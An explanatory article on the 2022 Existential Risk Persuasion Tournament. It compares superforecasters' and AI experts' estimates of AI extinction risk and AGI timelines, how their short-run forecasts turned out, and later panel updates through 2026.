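# Superforecasters' Long AGI Timelines and Their Low Estimates of AI Risk

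## What did superforecasters and experts forecast in 2022 about AGI and AI risk?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. People who study the subject disagree about when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about both in a competition called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants were specialists in AI and other global dangers, and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate prediction. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. One reason superforecasters gave for their lower figure was that AGI might come late, or not at all this century, which would leave little or no time for it to cause extinction by 2100.

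### How the tournament worked

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that won a forecasting competition held by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers online, scored their predictions, and each year gave the title to the best 2%, who then worked together in teams. It used the Brier score, which takes the difference between the probability given to each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the results. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that then occurs scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while someone who gives it 95% scores 0.005.

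Superforecasters earned their record in short-run geopolitical forecasting, on questions about such things as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold, mostly within a year or two. Hadshar (2023) points out in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is little evidence that this skill carries over to technical fields, distant dates or unprecedented events.

The XPT had 169 participants, apparently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives these two numbers the other way around, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, and the full tournament report lists 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 were AI experts, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

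*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director, describes the four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and revised again. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and FRI offered prizes for good explanations. Each team also wrote a "rationale", a summary of its members' main arguments. All this writing came to more than five million words.

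Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each also received a random subset of 45 other questions and could choose to answer more of them. The questions about when advanced AI would arrive received far fewer answers than the questions about risk.

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for a forecast about 2100 until the outcome is known. For dates after 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own forecasts and also scored better the more closely they predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. The hope is that thinking carefully about the question is the best way to predict what other careful people will conclude. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea by randomly assigning forecasters to reciprocal scoring, scoring against real outcomes, or a control group. The first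 group was as accurate as the second, and both beat the control group. Whether this holds for questions about the end of the century is unknown.

Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so the tournament forecasts don't reflect ChatGPT or anything later. The forecasters' rationales do mention GPT-3 and the image generators of summer 2022. FRI also ran a closing survey between November 2022 and February 2023, and some respondents may have tried ChatGPT before completing it.

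### The risk estimates

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. The median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% and 3%. These are the tournament's best-supported numbers on AI because they come from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts.

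Superforecasters thought extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war (0.074%), but they thought a nuclear catastrophe (4%) was more likely than an AI catastrophe. Karger said in the interview that superforecasters and experts gave nearly identical estimates, around 0.004%, for extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Forecasters can take a base rate for natural risks from a long physical record, which does not exist for AI.

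The ratio between AI experts' and superforecasters' risk estimates shrinks at later dates. For extinction by 2030, Hadshar gives medians of 0.02% for AI experts and 0.0001% for superforecasters, a ratio of 200. The medians for 2050 are 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37, and by 2100 the ratio is eight. The ratios for catastrophe also fall, from 35 to seven to between five and six. One would expect this pattern if superforecasters saw some of the same dangers but expected them later. It might also be an artefact of very small numbers, because forecasters who put the chance at one in a million may mean "no" rather than a precise probability.

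Some evidence supports that worry. In a separate Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave a median extinction risk of roughly 1 in 15 million, about six orders of magnitude below the 5% median among people who answered in percentages. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether the experts' 3% might also be a product of the percentage scale. An FRI employee replied that the format had probably affected the tournament less, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker than the one in the public survey could matter here.

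Four months of debate changed hardly anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, as people may do when no result that could embarrass them will arrive in their lifetime. Karger and colleagues also note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others would be.

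The participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower risks, but this is weaker support for the superforecasters than it first appears. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% in the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% in the top fifth of AI experts, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters also owed their better scores to their predictions of other superforecasters; the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar acknowledges that this may only reflect that superforecasters are a small circle who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another.

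### The timeline forecasts

FRI asked several questions about the date of AGI, with different tests for success, rather than putting one plain question to everybody. The table gives the medians, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| What FRI asked | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| *Tournament:* Will the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050, 2100? | 1%, 20.5%, 74.8% (27–32) | 9%, 46%, 87% (5) |
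| *Tournament:* When will there be "advanced AI", a single publicly known system that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions expertly across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play? | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (9) |
| *Closing survey:* Will there be AGI by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that changes the world as profoundly as that would? | 13% (78) | 20% (23) |
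| *Closing survey:* Will there be transformative AI (TAI) by 2070, meaning a year in which real world GDP exceeds 115% of its highest earlier level? | 3.8% (78) | 15% (23) |
| *Tournament:* Will real world GDP exceed 115% of its highest earlier level in any year by 2100? | 2.75% (34) | 25% (5) |
| *Closing survey:* The same question about GDP by 2100 | 3% (78) | 5% (23) |

On the first question, the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2100, with Bostrom as the judge of whether it had arrived. At least by that definition, it is wrong to summarize the tournament as showing that superforecasters do not expect AGI this century. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a public subject, but leaving the verdict to him is an odd test, because forecasters have to predict his judgment as well as progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters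 get right and wrong* lists the 2030 version of the question among those that resolve next.

The superforecasters' date for advanced AI was not unusual for its time either. Hadshar compares it with three earlier surveys of machine-learning researchers, whose medians for human-level machine intelligence, a harder test, fell between 2060 and 2068. Medians on the forecasting website Metaculus were much earlier than both, at 2028 for a weaker version of the test and 2040 for a stronger one. The superforecasters were also unsure of their date, and gave a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

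The closing survey is hard to reconcile with these answers. The probability that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. On the Bostrom question, superforecasters gave 20.5% for 2050 and 74.8% for 2100, and linear interpolation gives about 42% for 2070. Asked directly in the closing survey about AGI by 2070, they gave 13%, which is below even their 2050 figure. The gap was larger for AI experts, who gave 20%, compared with about 62% by interpolation.

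The difference between the two answers may be partly a matter of definition. Someone could consistently give both if they expected Bostrom to affirm that AGI exists and cheap AI to be able to replace all human labor only decades later. The answers may also differ partly because they came from different people, since most of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had never answered the Bostrom question. Hadshar recalculated the tournament medians using only those who also filled in the survey, and the medians barely changed. This rules out the explanation that superforecasters with short timelines had skipped the survey, but it does not show that the same people held both views.

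The forecasts for economic growth are inconsistent, and differing definitions can't explain why. Transformative AI by 2070 and growth above 15% by 2100 are the same event with different deadlines, so the second must be at least as likely as the first. Superforecasters gave 3.8% for the earlier deadline and 3% for the later one, a small inconsistency, but AI experts gave 15% and 5%. If each of the 23 experts had been consistent, their medians would have been too, so at least some of them contradicted themselves within one questionnaire. Perhaps they imagined something different when asked about "transformative AI" than when asked only about GDP.

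In the same survey, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%. Hadshar also put superforecasters' tournament forecasts, such as those of hardware prices and spending, into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when the computing power to train a transformative system will become affordable. The result was about a 35% chance by 2070, compared with the 3.8% that superforecasters gave for TAI when FRI asked them directly. Hadshar warns against reading the 35% as their opinion, because the model needs other inputs that they didn't supply and defines "transformative" by an impact like the Industrial Revolution's rather than by a growth rate.

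The survey answers deserve somewhat less trust than the tournament answers because FRI paid nothing for accuracy in the survey and people filled it in without discussion. However, the survey reached more than twice as many superforecasters and over four times as many AI experts as the Bostrom question did. In every version of the questions, superforecasters expected each milestone later than AI experts did, or thought it less likely. The size of the gap varied so widely with the wording that no single figure describes it. On AGI by 2070, the groups were seven percentage points apart. On TAI, the experts' figure was four times the superforecasters', because most superforecasters who could imagine AI replacing human labor did not seem to expect growth of 15% a year to follow.

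### Who answered

Five people are a poor sample of AI experts, as the growth question shows. Karger said in the interview that it was one of the strongest disagreements in the tournament apart from risk itself, with AI experts at 25% and superforecasters at 2% or 3%. But only five AI experts were behind the 25%. When 23 answered the same question in the closing survey, their median was 5%, which removed most of the disagreement. The Bostrom figures of 9%, 46% and 87% come from a group of the same size and could be just as unreliable. During the tournament, the spread of views on the Bostrom question narrowed by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among the AI experts, but in a group of five, one or two people changing their minds could cause that increase.

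FRI recruited the larger group of AI experts by contacting relevant organisations, university departments and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Tetlock's team also posted a call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11%. People who already worry about a danger are more likely to spend months on a tournament about it, so a random sample of AI researchers might well have given an estimate below 3%.

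Attrition could have added to this, since about 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that the experts who stayed were probably unusually open to strange ideas, such as extinction from AI, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Several participants have since complained about the quality of the work. One recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Another had seen teammates give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. In a comment on FRI's announcement, one participant described hasty notes from teammates, feedback that often took more than a week to arrive, and a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. These accounts come from a handful of the 169 participants, and a few careless answers have little effect on a median. The complaints matter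 more for interpreting the debate. If many participants barely read each other's arguments, the lack of persuasion is weak evidence that the two sides couldn't have persuaded each other. This concern was a large part of why FRI brought back a smaller group in 2023 to study the disagreement over AI at length.

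## Why did superforecasters expect AGI late, and has their case held up?

The rationales teams wrote during the tournament are the best record of why many superforecasters expected AGI late. Hadshar sorted the arguments into those for longer timelines and those for shorter ones. The quotations have a team number but no name, so a reader can't tell how many superforecasters shared a view, or whether a given quotation came from an expert.

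### Limits of current methods

Seven teams had some doubt that scaling, which means using more computing power, more data and larger models, would be enough to produce AGI. One wrote that current research "is a dead end for AGI" and that researchers would need something better than deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Another expected AGI to require at least one paradigm shift and probably a few, and added that the timing of scientific breakthroughs is hard to predict. Some forecasters thought researchers would first have to understand human thinking much better.

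One team argued that earlier approaches to AI had improved quickly after a new tool appeared and then run into that tool's limits. Growth of this kind follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first. A forecaster who extends the trend will miss the point where it levels off, and the team thought no one could know in advance where that point lies. This is a good reason to give a wide range of dates but a weaker reason to give a late one, since the curve might level off only after AI has passed human ability.

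The counterargument to long timelines in the tournament was the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. One team admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Those members thought that more computing power and data probably couldn't remove every bottleneck, but that AGI might arrive this century even if some remained.

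Forecasters also doubted that one system could become good at many different things. AI had done best where large, reliable data sets existed, and one team pointed out that "most human behavior is not yet digitized". Others cited Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that handled a range of unrelated tasks. Gato shows that one system can combine tasks, but it is weak evidence against the worry that doing all of them well would take more data and computing power than anyone will have.

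The forecast dates were late partly because of how the question was worded. One of the four tests for "advanced AI" was learning to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and several forecasters suspected that developers of a powerful system might never bother with the game. A forecaster who reasoned this way could give a late date while expecting very capable AI much sooner.

### The history of hype

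People have worked on AI for about 75 years, and many have announced success too early. Teams cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 had been too optimistic, and one team recommended treating the forecasts of AI experts and enthusiasts skeptically. Some forecasters also thought the Metaculus community was too optimistic about AI.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who expected more from AI than many of the others did, wrote in a blog post after the tournament that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who considered it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who had developed a mathematical treatment of causation, and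 the man began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey could see why people who follow AI through headlines were skeptical, since a field rarely switches quickly from overstating its progress to understating it.

Forecasters on the other side replied that the most recent errors had gone in the opposite direction, with researchers reaching milestones sooner than expected. One team noted that the Metaculus date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. It also cited surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecast for human-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 37 years away in 2022. The surveys are weaker evidence than they seem, because six years passed between them and the expected date moved only from 2061 to 2059.

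The same team suggested deferring somewhat to people who had studied timelines for a long time, and who tended to give earlier dates. It named Ajeya Cotra, the Metaculus community and Kurzweil, who was also cited in the tournament as a warning. This deference has a selection problem, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to spend years studying it. The history of hype is a reason to discount enthusiasts' forecasts, but it isn't a basis for choosing a different date.

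### Obstacles outside the laboratory

Other arguments for late AGI, or for none this century, concerned events that might interrupt research. Teams mentioned wars, economic downturns, laws to slow AI down, and attacks by states or criminals on AI systems. One team relayed the idea that we live in a simulation whose operators would stop us from building AGI. In response to the argument about war, forecasters said an arms race could just as well speed up research. Some forecasters gave "never" as their latest plausible date for advanced AI because they put the chance of human extinction over such a long period above 5%.

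The median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2100, which leaves 25% for all the obstacles combined, including the failure of scaling. By that measure, most superforecasters expected a delay rather than a permanent block. Individual views varied widely. One team described forecasts near 0% for 2030, between 15% and 40% for 2050 and around 70% for 2100, while a member of another team apparently gave 55% for 2030 and 100% for 2050.

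### The case in numbers

Hadshar (2023) details the comparison with Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The comparison shows how much of the late date depended on superforecasters' forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. Cotra published the model in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

Cotra's model starts with an estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative system using 2020 methods. Nobody had trained one, so she based her estimates on biology. Her reference points, or "anchors", include the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime and the computation performed over all of evolution. These differ hugely, so the model expresses the requirement as a broad probability distribution. It then projects how much computation developers will be able to afford each year, as chips get cheaper and budgets grow,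 and how much algorithmic progress will reduce the requirement. The probability that developers will have enough computation by a given year is the share of the distribution that falls within what they can afford by then.

| Input to the model | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
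| Computing cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The computation that the largest project can buy equals its budget multiplied by the computation each dollar buys. It doubles about every 15 months with Cotra's figures and about every 33 months with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, and FRI had asked them about a narrow image-classification task on which progress is probably easier than on AI in general.

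The chance that a developer could afford the necessary computation by 2050 was 46% with Cotra's inputs and about 20% with the superforecasters' inputs. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050 when she published the model, and she revised it to 2040 in 2022. The superforecasters' inputs implied a median of about 2090, with a range from about 2065 to after 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's publications give different dates for that last median. Hadshar's post on timelines gives 2080, while the post on Cotra's model and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* both give 2090. The later date fits the model's results better, since the model gives a probability of 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, and a straight line between those points reaches 50% in 2088.

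Assumptions about spending made the most difference. The superforecasters' figures imply that the largest training run would cost roughly $300 million in 2050, while Cotra expected a developer to be willing to pay $100 billion by 2040. Many forecasters had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked how much companies and governments could eventually afford if they thought the payoff was large enough. Some teams thought that training costs had levelled off at around $10 million and that technology companies were cutting back. One team suggested that the recent spending might be "just researchers showing off" and that companies might soon stop.

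These forecasts soon proved wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the cost of a leading training run in 2023 at $60 million, well above the $35 million that superforecasters expected for 2024. By mid-2023, the amount of computation a dollar could buy was already outside their 90% range. This error arose partly because the question asked about retail prices, while large companies pay a half to a third as much. Carelessness also contributed, since some forecasters used old data and predicted future prices higher than those at the time. Cotra's hardware forecast was closer but also wrong, and in 2022 she lowered her estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar training run by 2025.

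A second model, which Epoch AI published in 2023, gives a similar result. It replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, which describe how an AI system's performance improves as developers train it with more computation. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' forecasts into it, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065. The main cause was again slower growth in spending, which superforecasters put at 6% to 11% a year and Epoch AI at 34% to 91%.

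But low forecasts of spending can't explain most of the superforecasters' skepticism. Epoch AI's model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 even with the superforecasters' own inputs, and Cotra's gives 35%, but they gave only 3.8% when FRI asked them directly. Part of the gap may come from the definition in FRI's question, since superforecasters may have doubted that even very capable AI would make the economy grow by more than 15% in a year. Their comments also suggest that they would have rejected Cotra's assumptions. Their skepticism therefore rests largely on the argument about breakthroughs, which forecasts of budgets or chip prices can't settle.

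### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (September 2025) reports that both groups underestimated AI progress and that superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
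|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

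These results weaken the argument from hype. Superforecasters discounted AI on the grounds that forecasts about it are usually too optimistic, but over these three years their own forecasts were much too pessimistic. However, the four results count for less than four independent failures would, because they all depend on the same advance in language models.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology, but experts more so. For 2024, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general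 habit of discounting promises about new technology would produce this pattern, making superforecasters more accurate on carbon capture and less accurate on AI.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no sign that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

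FRI found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so these results do little to show whose views on long-run risk to trust. The experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are a reason to take them more seriously on the near-term pace of AI, but they lend little support to the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk.

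The results are also weaker evidence about the date of AGI than they seem. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people, most of them with some experience in AI, forecast how AI would develop during 2025. They predicted benchmark scores well. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of how close AGI is. This reasoning does not defend the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts, because they expected the benchmark gains themselves to be slow.

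The survey's largest miss was on revenue. Respondents expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion, nearly five times the level a year earlier. Revenue isn't profit, but this growth counts against the suggestion in the tournament that companies would soon see little return and stop spending.

### Timelines in 2026

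Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050.

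Those years assume that AGI arrives this century. An 80% chance that it does, with even odds of arrival by 2047 if so, amounts to about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. The two questions have different judges and definitions, so the rise from about 20% to about 40% is only a rough measure of how much superforecasters' views changed. The same calculation gives 40% by 2050 for the experts, slightly below the 46% from the five AI experts in the tournament. The two groups therefore seem to have converged mainly because superforecasters raised their estimates.

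LEAP has more direct evidence of that movement. In mid-2025 and again in this wave, panelists rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, which about halved the gap between the two groups.

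On one measure of software work, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that a model can complete. Superforecasters expected a model to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and experts by 2030. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that a model could complete at that rate took about an hour and a half. On 8 May METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Both groups had expected about three and a half hours by the end of the year, so most of the progress they forecast for the rest of 2026 had happened before the survey closed.

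Even people with very short timelines have not been far wrong about the pace of progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. Together with the METR result, this is strong evidence against the view that scaling was about to stall in 2022. It is weaker evidence that AGI as LEAP defines it is close, because LEAP's definition covers every non-physical occupation and METR's figures cover only software. Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. In 2025 an AI system scored above the human baseline on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, but Epoch AI warns that these problems give quick, clear feedback, which real research on large codebases seldom does.

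## How much higher is the risk forecast if AGI is assumed to come early?

If a forecaster comes to expect AGI sooner, their estimate of extinction by 2100 should usually rise, and a simple formula gives the size of the increase. AGI either arrives by a given date, such as 2070, or it doesn't, so the total risk has two parts:

P(extinction by 2100) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction by 2100 | AGI by 2070) + P(no AGI by 2070) × P(extinction by 2100 | no AGI by 2070)

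The vertical bar means "given". Each part multiplies the chance of a scenario by the risk within that scenario.

Expecting AGI later lowers a forecaster's total risk estimate in two ways. A forecaster who thinks AGI may not arrive this century puts more weight on the scenario with less risk. The risk given AGI is also lower, because AGI that arrives in 2090, for example, has only ten years to cause extinction before 2100. The formula captures the effect of later arrival only roughly, since AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2069 both count as arriving "by 2070".

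### The conditional forecasts of 2022

FRI did not ask for conditional forecasts of extinction during the tournament, but it did in the closing survey. The definitions of AGI (roughly, cheap AI that can replace human labor) and TAI (a year of growth above 15%) were the same as in the survey's timeline questions. Hadshar gives these medians for the risk of extinction:

| Assumption and deadline | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
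|---|---|---|
| No assumption, by 2100 (tournament forecast) | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| TAI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| TAI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% |

The top row is lower than the tournament's main figures of 0.38% and 3% because it covers only the people who also filled in the survey. Leaving out about ten of the 88 superforecasters cut their median by two-fifths. Small differences between these numbers therefore mean little.

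Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' risk estimate, to 1%, and tripled the experts'. That 1% is still well below the 3% that AI experts gave in the tournament without assuming AGI, so long timelines can't be the only reason for the superforecasters' low estimates. They also doubted that AGI would kill everyone if it came, partly because people in remote places would be hard to reach.

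By this formula, early AGI accounts for a little over half of the superforecasters' risk estimate. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 1% risk of extinction if it arrived by then, which together contribute 0.13 percentage points to their total of 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points must come from the 87% of cases without AGI by 2070, which implies a risk of about 0.11% in those cases. For the experts, the same calculation gives 1.2 of their 2 percentage points from early AGI, and a 1% risk if AGI does not arrive by 2070.

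The experts' implied risk forecast if AGI does not arrive by 2070 was about as high as the superforecasters' forecast if it does. Some of the risk the experts saw could come from AGI arriving between 2071 and 2100, and some from AI that is dangerous but cannot replace all human labor.

Replacing AGI with TAI gives quite a different result. Superforecasters gave TAI by 2070 only a 3.8% chance, so futures where it arrives by then contribute about 0.04 of the 0.225 percentage points in their risk forecast. For experts, those futures contribute 0.45 of 2 points. Both groups apparently thought most of the danger lay in futures without explosive growth before 2070. This is plausible because an AI able to kill everyone might do so before the economy had a year of 15% growth.

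The forecasts for 2200 are the best evidence of how much the time allowed after AGI matters. Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters thought extinction by 2200 was three times as likely as extinction by 2100, so about two-thirds of the risk they saw fell after 2100. Experts' estimate rose only from 6% to 7%. Superforecasters seem to have expected any disaster to develop slowly, while experts expected the danger to come in the decades just after AGI. A deadline of 2100 therefore makes the two groups look further apart than a later deadline would.

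The tournament and the survey worded their questions differently, which could affect all of these comparisons. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI and counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. The survey told people to assume AGI by 2070 and then asked for the probability of "human extinction", without mentioning a cause or a population threshold. In the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, the same figure they later gave in the survey assuming AGI. If the survey answers cover extinction from any cause, they might show no increase. Most respondents probably did have AI in mind, and Hadshar treats their answers that way, but the fourfold increase is less certain than the table suggests. Anyone who counted only the death of everyone as extinction would have given a lower figure, which would make the comparison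 understate the increase.

### Timelines and the gap between the groups

In the full tournament, the experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. How much of that gap comes from timelines depends heavily on what counts as AGI. If we assume for simplicity that AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives by the forecast date, each group's risk is its probability of AGI by then multiplied by its risk given AGI. The eightfold gap is therefore the ratio of the groups' AGI probabilities multiplied by the ratio of their risks given AGI. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each ratio can be expressed as a share of the gap.

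The experts' 20% for AGI by 2070 is about 1.5 times the superforecasters' 13%. On a log scale, a factor of 1.5 is about a fifth of a factor of eight, so timelines account for about a fifth of the gap. The table applies the same method to three of the timeline questions Hadshar reports.

| Milestone | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 | 7% |
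| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 | 21% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 | 66% |

These shares are rough calculations from published medians, not FRI findings. The 7% is based on only five AI experts. The other two rows come from the closing survey, while the eightfold gap comes from the tournament itself, which had more respondents.

The product of two medians can also differ from the median of each person's product. For example, if three forecasters give AGI a 1%, 10% and 50% chance, and put the risk given AGI at 1%, 20% and 0.1% respectively, the medians are 10% and 1%, which multiply to 0.1%. But the forecasters' total risks are 0.01%, 2% and 0.05%, with a median of 0.05%. Measuring how far this distorts the shares in the table would require the individual answers.

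The 66% also assumes that all the risk depends on TAI by 2070, but the conditional forecasts imply that only about a fifth of it does. Giving superforecasters the experts' timelines, while leaving their views of the danger unchanged, avoids this assumption. Their estimate then rises from 0.225% to about 0.29% with a 20% chance of AGI by 2070, or to about 0.32% with a 15% chance of TAI. The experts who answered the same survey estimated 2%, so these changes close only 11% and 15% of the gap on the log scale. These figures probably understate the effect a little, since someone who adopted the experts' timelines would also expect AGI to come earlier within the period and have longer to do harm.

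The two groups' forecasts are closer when both make the same assumption about AI progress. The experts' estimate is about nine times the superforecasters' without any such assumption, six times if both assume AGI by 2070, and three times if both assume TAI. The groups may agree more about TAI because it is defined by a visible effect on the economy, whereas people can imagine AGI in a world that has hardly changed. But the experts' estimate was 6% with AGI and 3% with TAI, and with 23 respondents that difference could be chance.

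Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who tried to persuade others to take AI progress more seriously, wrote after the tournament that the debate had left large disagreements about whether AI would have a big impact this century. He guessed that "something like half of that" came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become this century. His guess was about the disagreement over AI's impact, not the gap in extinction estimates, and how powerful AI becomes is a different question from when AGI arrives. Two people can both expect AGI in 2050 and disagree about whether it will ever be much more capable than a human.

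McCluskey wished the debate had focused on when AGI would become dangerous if its goals differed from ours, and on how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. A forecaster could answer both questions without predicting when AGI will arrive. McCluskey's guess is one participant's impression, but it suggests that calculations based only on arrival dates miss part of the disagreement about AI itself.

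### Faster progress in later surveys

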